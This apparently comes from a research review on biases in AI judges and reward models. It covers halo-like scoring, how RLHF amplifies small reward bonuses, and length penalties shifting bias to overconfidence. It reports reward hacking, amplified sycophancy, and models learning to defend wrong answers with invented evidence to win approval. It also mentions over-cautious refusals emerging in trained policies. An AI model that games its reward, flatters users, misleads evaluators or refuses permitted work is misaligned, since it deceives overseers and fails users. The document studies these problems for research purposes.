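Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, tested four models as judges of summaries, dialogues and essays. The models' marks for separate qualities explained between 75.5% and 93.4% of the variation in their overall scores. But their ranking of which qualities mattered most barely correlated with people's (between −0.07 and 0.20).

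Bhat and Varma then made one quality of a text worse at a time. If the judge builds its overall score from the marks for each quality, the mark for the damaged quality should fall and lower the overall score, while the other marks stay about the same. If the judge marks from a general impression, the other marks should fall too. Bhat and Varma found that an overall score could be easy to reconstruct from the marks without being properly sensitive to this damage. This is evidence against using the marks to explain how the judge reached its score, but it does not establish that the marks came from a general impression.

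The structure of the rubric explained about 38% of the differences in how the scores related to one another, while the choice of model explained only 2%. This counts against the idea that each model has its own fixed tendency towards halo. It suggests that the format of the task largely determines how scores relate to one another, much as some marking schemes encourage halo errors in people.

In the study by Feuer and colleagues, scores on the separate criteria explained much less of the variation in the overall verdict. They explained about 74% for GPT-4o-mini, 55% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 48% for QwQ-32B when it reasoned first, and only about 10% to 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. If one general impression had determined both the separate scores and the overall verdict, the scores should have predicted the verdict well.

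The figures for DeepSeek-R1-32B partly reflect unusable output. It failed to give a readable verdict in 13% to 17% of these cases, which the researchers recorded as ties. For all the judges, conciseness was more distinct from the other criteria and had little influence on the overall verdict. This fits poorly with an impression that raises every mark equally. Conciseness is also easy to check, so an impression may have affected it less.

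A leaderboard can hide these inconsistencies. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings for whole models, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the ratings. That near-perfect fit is weak evidence that the judge followed its criteria when it compared two particular responses.

### Whether separate scoring makes the marks more accurate

Lower correlations between scores are useful only if the scores also become more accurate, and the evidence for that is mixed. Rao and Callison-Burch ran AI judges on nine human-labelled datasets, scoring the criteria either separately or together. The choice did not change their main conclusions about accuracy. In both formats, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on criteria with a graded scale.

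The experiments on rubric interference also compared both formats with verdicts from GPT-4.1 on HealthBench:

| Judge | Agreement when marking separately | Agreement when marking together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The two smaller judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they marked the criteria together, while the two larger ones agreed with it slightly more often when they marked them separately. GPT-4.1 is not a perfect standard, but these results don't support assuming that separate marking is always better. The researchers suggest that related criteria sometimes provide useful context.

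The value of scoring criteria separately also depends on how the marks will be used. Feuer and colleagues found that separate scoring changed the scores greatly but left the ranking of models largely the same. It may therefore add little for someone who only wants to know which chatbot is best, but it matters more to a teacher who wants to use the individual marks as feedback.

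## What changes when a model is trained against the scorer

A policy trained against a scorer adapts to it, so any irrelevant feature that the scorer overrates tends to become more common in the policy's outputs. The classic halo experiments had no such feedback. Landy and Sigall chose their essays and photographs in advance, so a reader who liked one photograph did not make the next author more attractive.

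### How training amplifies a small bonus

The ideal policy takes each response's probability under the frozen copy of the policy, called the reference policy, multiplies it by exp(reward / β), and rescales the results. Suppose β is 0.5 and the scorer gives one extra point for a confident phrase. The odds of a response with the phrase, relative to an otherwise identical response without it, are then multiplied by e², or about 7.4. If 10% of the reference policy's responses contain the phrase and all the responses are otherwise equally good, 45% will contain it after training. If half contain it, the share rises to 88%.

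Training has much less effect on features that the reference policy hardly ever produces. A phrase that appears in one response in 10,000 would still appear in fewer than one in 1,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the extreme case, where β approaches zero and the ideal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy can produce at all.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when this kind of training makes a behaviour more common. They focused on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the result applies to any feature that a response either has or lacks. The feature becomes more common when the average of exp(reward / β) is higher among the reference policy's responses with the feature than among those without it.

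When β is large, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. When β is small, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose 90% of the responses that agree with a user score 0 and the other 10% score 4, while every response that corrects the user scores 1. Correction has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.4. At a β of 4, training makes agreement rarer, because the averages of exp(reward / β) are 1.17 for agreement and 1.28 for correction. At a β of 0.5, they are 299 and 7.4, so the odds of agreement rise about fortyfold, which a test that compared only average scores would miss.

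Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every set-up they tried. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty for drifting from the reference policy fails as a safeguard when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that very large errors are not rare enough.

A bias can grow at several stages. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a reward model learns a preference for agreement from annotators' choices and the policy then amplifies it. The scorer may exaggerate people's preferences before any policy trains on its scores. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that GPT-4 and people both preferred longer text, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, GPT-4 usually more strongly. GPT-4 also favored emojis and hyperlinks, but people did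 not.

Developers sometimes make the trained policy the new reference and train again. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward / β), so *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats k rounds as roughly equivalent to one round with β divided by k. At a β of 0.5, the confident phrase would multiply a response's odds by about 3,000 after four rounds, compared with 7.4 after one. In experiments, repeated rounds and a single round at a lower β produced equivalent reward model scores, but true quality was significantly higher with repeated rounds.

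### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training amplified a verbal habit in ChatGPT. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models used it even more. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. When the company compared responses to the same problems, the reward tended to be higher for responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

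The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt as in responses with it, even though the reward applied only to the latter. Some of these responses became training data for later models. A scorer's bias can therefore affect kinds of responses it never rated.

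People may well enjoy a playful metaphor, so a human rater might also have given the first goblin metaphor a small bonus. The halo experiments gave no reason to expect such metaphors to spread.

### Penalizing length made a model overconfident

Developers who notice a bias usually try to correct the scorer. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether correcting one bias can move the problem to another feature. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models from the earlier tests of padding and hedging. They subtracted a penalty for length from its scores:

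reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The researchers trained four policies for 600 steps each at λ values of 0, 4 and 8. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They also gave the policies multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
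| Average response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the larger penalty, the policies gave shorter responses, as intended, but became less accurate on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had neither side effect, so the penalty was responsible. At a λ of 4, the changes were too small to be clear from four runs. Sycophancy, measured by how often a policy abandoned a right answer when the user questioned it, did not change significantly.

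This is good evidence that the penalty did harm, but weaker evidence that the reward model's bias towards confidence caused it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy. Accuracy at a λ of 8 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues used only one starting policy and one reward model, and did not check directly whether the reward model had pushed the policy towards confidence. If the experiment were repeated with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence, and the policy became just as overconfident, the bias would not be needed to explain the result.

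### Why a fixed set of responses cannot show whether a correction worked

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the corrected scores with one trained on the original scores. What matters is whether true quality changed and whether any irrelevant feature other than the target changed:

| | No other irrelevant feature changed | Another irrelevant feature changed |
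|---|---|---|
| Quality rose | Bias removed | Improvement with a side effect |
| Quality stayed the same | No effect | Bias moved |
| Quality fell | Overcorrection | Bias moved, with harm |

They call a moved bias "reward bias substitution", and put the result at a λ of 8 in the harmful category.

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed collection of responses, such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no such test can reliably tell whether the correction removed a bias, moved it, or overcorrected for it, even with a perfect measure of quality. Their proof includes an example where the test results are identical but the outcomes of training differ.

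In a simplified version, a reward model's score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, but only quality matters. The three are unrelated in the test responses, and the correction removes length from the score. In the policy's own responses, however, length may go together with the other two. Suppose each feature has a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Rewarding length then also raises the average of any feature that correlates with it, and the correction reverses that rise:

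change in confidence = −(correlation between length and confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation between length and quality) / β

The table shows results for four starting policies when β is 0.5. The correlations between length and confidence are negative, unlike those in the original proof, to match the direction of the change in the experiment.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
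|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +1 | −0.2 | Bias moved, with harm |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

The scorer, the correction and the test responses are the same in every row. If the test responses come from the starting policy, researchers can estimate the outcome of training by giving each response a weight of exp(reward / β). But the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

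Fixed tests can still help predict how well a policy will do after training. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which the RewardBench accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the performance of the resulting policies. The correlation was 0.75 when the reward models only picked the best of several responses.

Results on a fixed test can mislead in practice. The correction by Huang and colleagues nearly eliminated the overall correlation between length and score, but it did not consistently improve the responses that reward models chose. Lamparth and colleagues had five reward models each choose the best of 64 responses, with and without the correction. On general requests, the corrected choices won slightly less than half of the comparisons for two reward models (48.7% and 48.2%), slightly more than half for two others, and about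 half for the fifth. On maths questions, the correction lowered the accuracy of the Allen Institute model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%.

### What published remedies report

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in this kind of training. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two the fall appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 did not isolate or measure the effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's responses.

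Many of these remedies may have worked, since missing evidence is not evidence of failure. To show that a remedy has removed a bias, Lamparth and colleagues ask developers to do four things:

- Train a policy briefly on the corrected scores, or use them to pick the best of several responses, and measure the change in quality.
- Measure other irrelevant features in the resulting responses, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
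- Report how widely the scores vary before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies of different origins.

If quality falls, developers can also try the correction at partial strength. An improvement at a lower strength would suggest the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the correction probably removed useful information. Even a remedy that passes all these tests could have moved the bias to a feature nobody measured.

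### Whether a halo account would have foreseen the overconfidence

Long answers and confident answers may both seem competent. If a scorer forms a single impression of competence from length and confidence, a policy that loses points for length could regain them by sounding more confident. The halo effect could therefore have given reason to expect this result.

But a shared impression does not by itself make a length penalty change the policy's confidence. If length and confidence each add a fixed amount to the impression and are unrelated in the policy's responses, confident wording raises the score as much as it did before the penalty, so the ideal policy's confidence stays the same. A shared impression would change the policy's confidence only if confident wording helped short answers more than long ones, perhaps because a long answer already seems competent.

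A correlation between length and hedging in the policy's responses could explain the result more simply. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models hedge and elaborate more when they are uncertain, which makes their responses longer. A length penalty would then favour responses with fewer hedges, even if the scorer gave no weight to confidence.

Skywork-Llama-8B penalized hedging in the earlier tests, but the policies trained on its scores without a length penalty did not become more confident. This is consistent with the correlation account, but also with a shared impression in which confident wording adds little to a long answer.

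A length penalty might also encourage features that correlate with shorter responses, such as agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After accounting for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. However, the length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

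Miao and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a similar length penalty and a different reward model, and the policies developed over-cautious refusals. Refusals tend to be short but hardly seem competent, so a correlation between brevity and refusal explains this better than a shared impression of competence. However, Miao and colleagues only showed examples and did not compare them with a policy trained without the penalty.

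Some of the reward model's other preferences are also hard to connect with competence. A separate audit tested Skywork-Llama-8B on 17 features and found 10 that it favoured but an AI judge disfavoured, including invented quotations from named officials and triple spaces between words. Triple spaces surely would not impress a human reader, though an invented quotation might.

Evidence from inside reward models is ambiguous. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector trained on responses that exploit a preference for agreement could also detect responses that exploit a preference for length. This result could reflect either a shared impression or a correlation between the two.

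Without training a policy, researchers could test whether a shared impression causes the overconfidence. They would write short and long versions of the same answers, each with hedged and confident wording, and check whether confident wording raises the score more for the short ones. Equal gains would count against a shared impression. Larger gains for short answers would support it, but the scorer could have learned that pattern from its training data, so people would also need to rate how competent the same answers seem.

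A more decisive experiment would vary the correlation between length and hedging. Researchers would use the same reward model and length penalty to train one policy whose longer responses initially hedge more and another whose hedging is initially unrelated to length. Only the first policy should become more confident if the correlation fully explains the effect, but both should if a shared impression also contributes.

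### How a trained scorer differs from a human rater

Averaging the marks of many people reduces their independent errors but does not remove biases they share. If 25 raters make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is a fifth as large. A standard reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so repeated scoring does not reduce its error, and training repeats that error at every step. Using several reward models is only a partial solution, because they can share a bias. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which policies still learned to write longer summaries when a group of reward models scored the summaries.

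The same consistency makes a reward model much easier to study. Landy and Sigall had to compare different students, because a student who had read an essay once could not judge it afresh with a different photograph. A researcher can score a response with a reward model, change one feature, and score it again, and that change accounts for the whole difference in score.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that when reward models scored single words, more common words tended to get higher scores. This held in all ten models tested when the prompt contained the word "best", and in seven when it contained "worst". The tendency of common words to be positive did not explain the pattern. The paper compares it to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things they have encountered often, but as with the halo effect, the cause in models may be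 different.

Researchers can also edit a trained scorer directly, which they cannot do with a human rater. For example, they can remove the direction for hedging from its internal state. However, editing a scorer does not repair policies already trained on its scores. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model kept mentioning goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool.

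The classic experiments also limited how strong a feature could become, because the researchers chose the photographs. Training has no such built-in limit. In one case, adjusting images to raise a preference model's score made "unattractive" faces highly attractive. The drift penalty slows the process, and developers can stop it, but the scorer may not detect a problem. A reward model that scores each response separately cannot detect that the policy has used the same metaphor a thousand times, though a person who read all those responses would probably tire of it.

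A model trained on people's judgements can also learn to exploit their errors. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which models learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. The models won more approval from human evaluators, but their answers were hardly more correct. Replacing a reward model with human raters would therefore not remove the problem.
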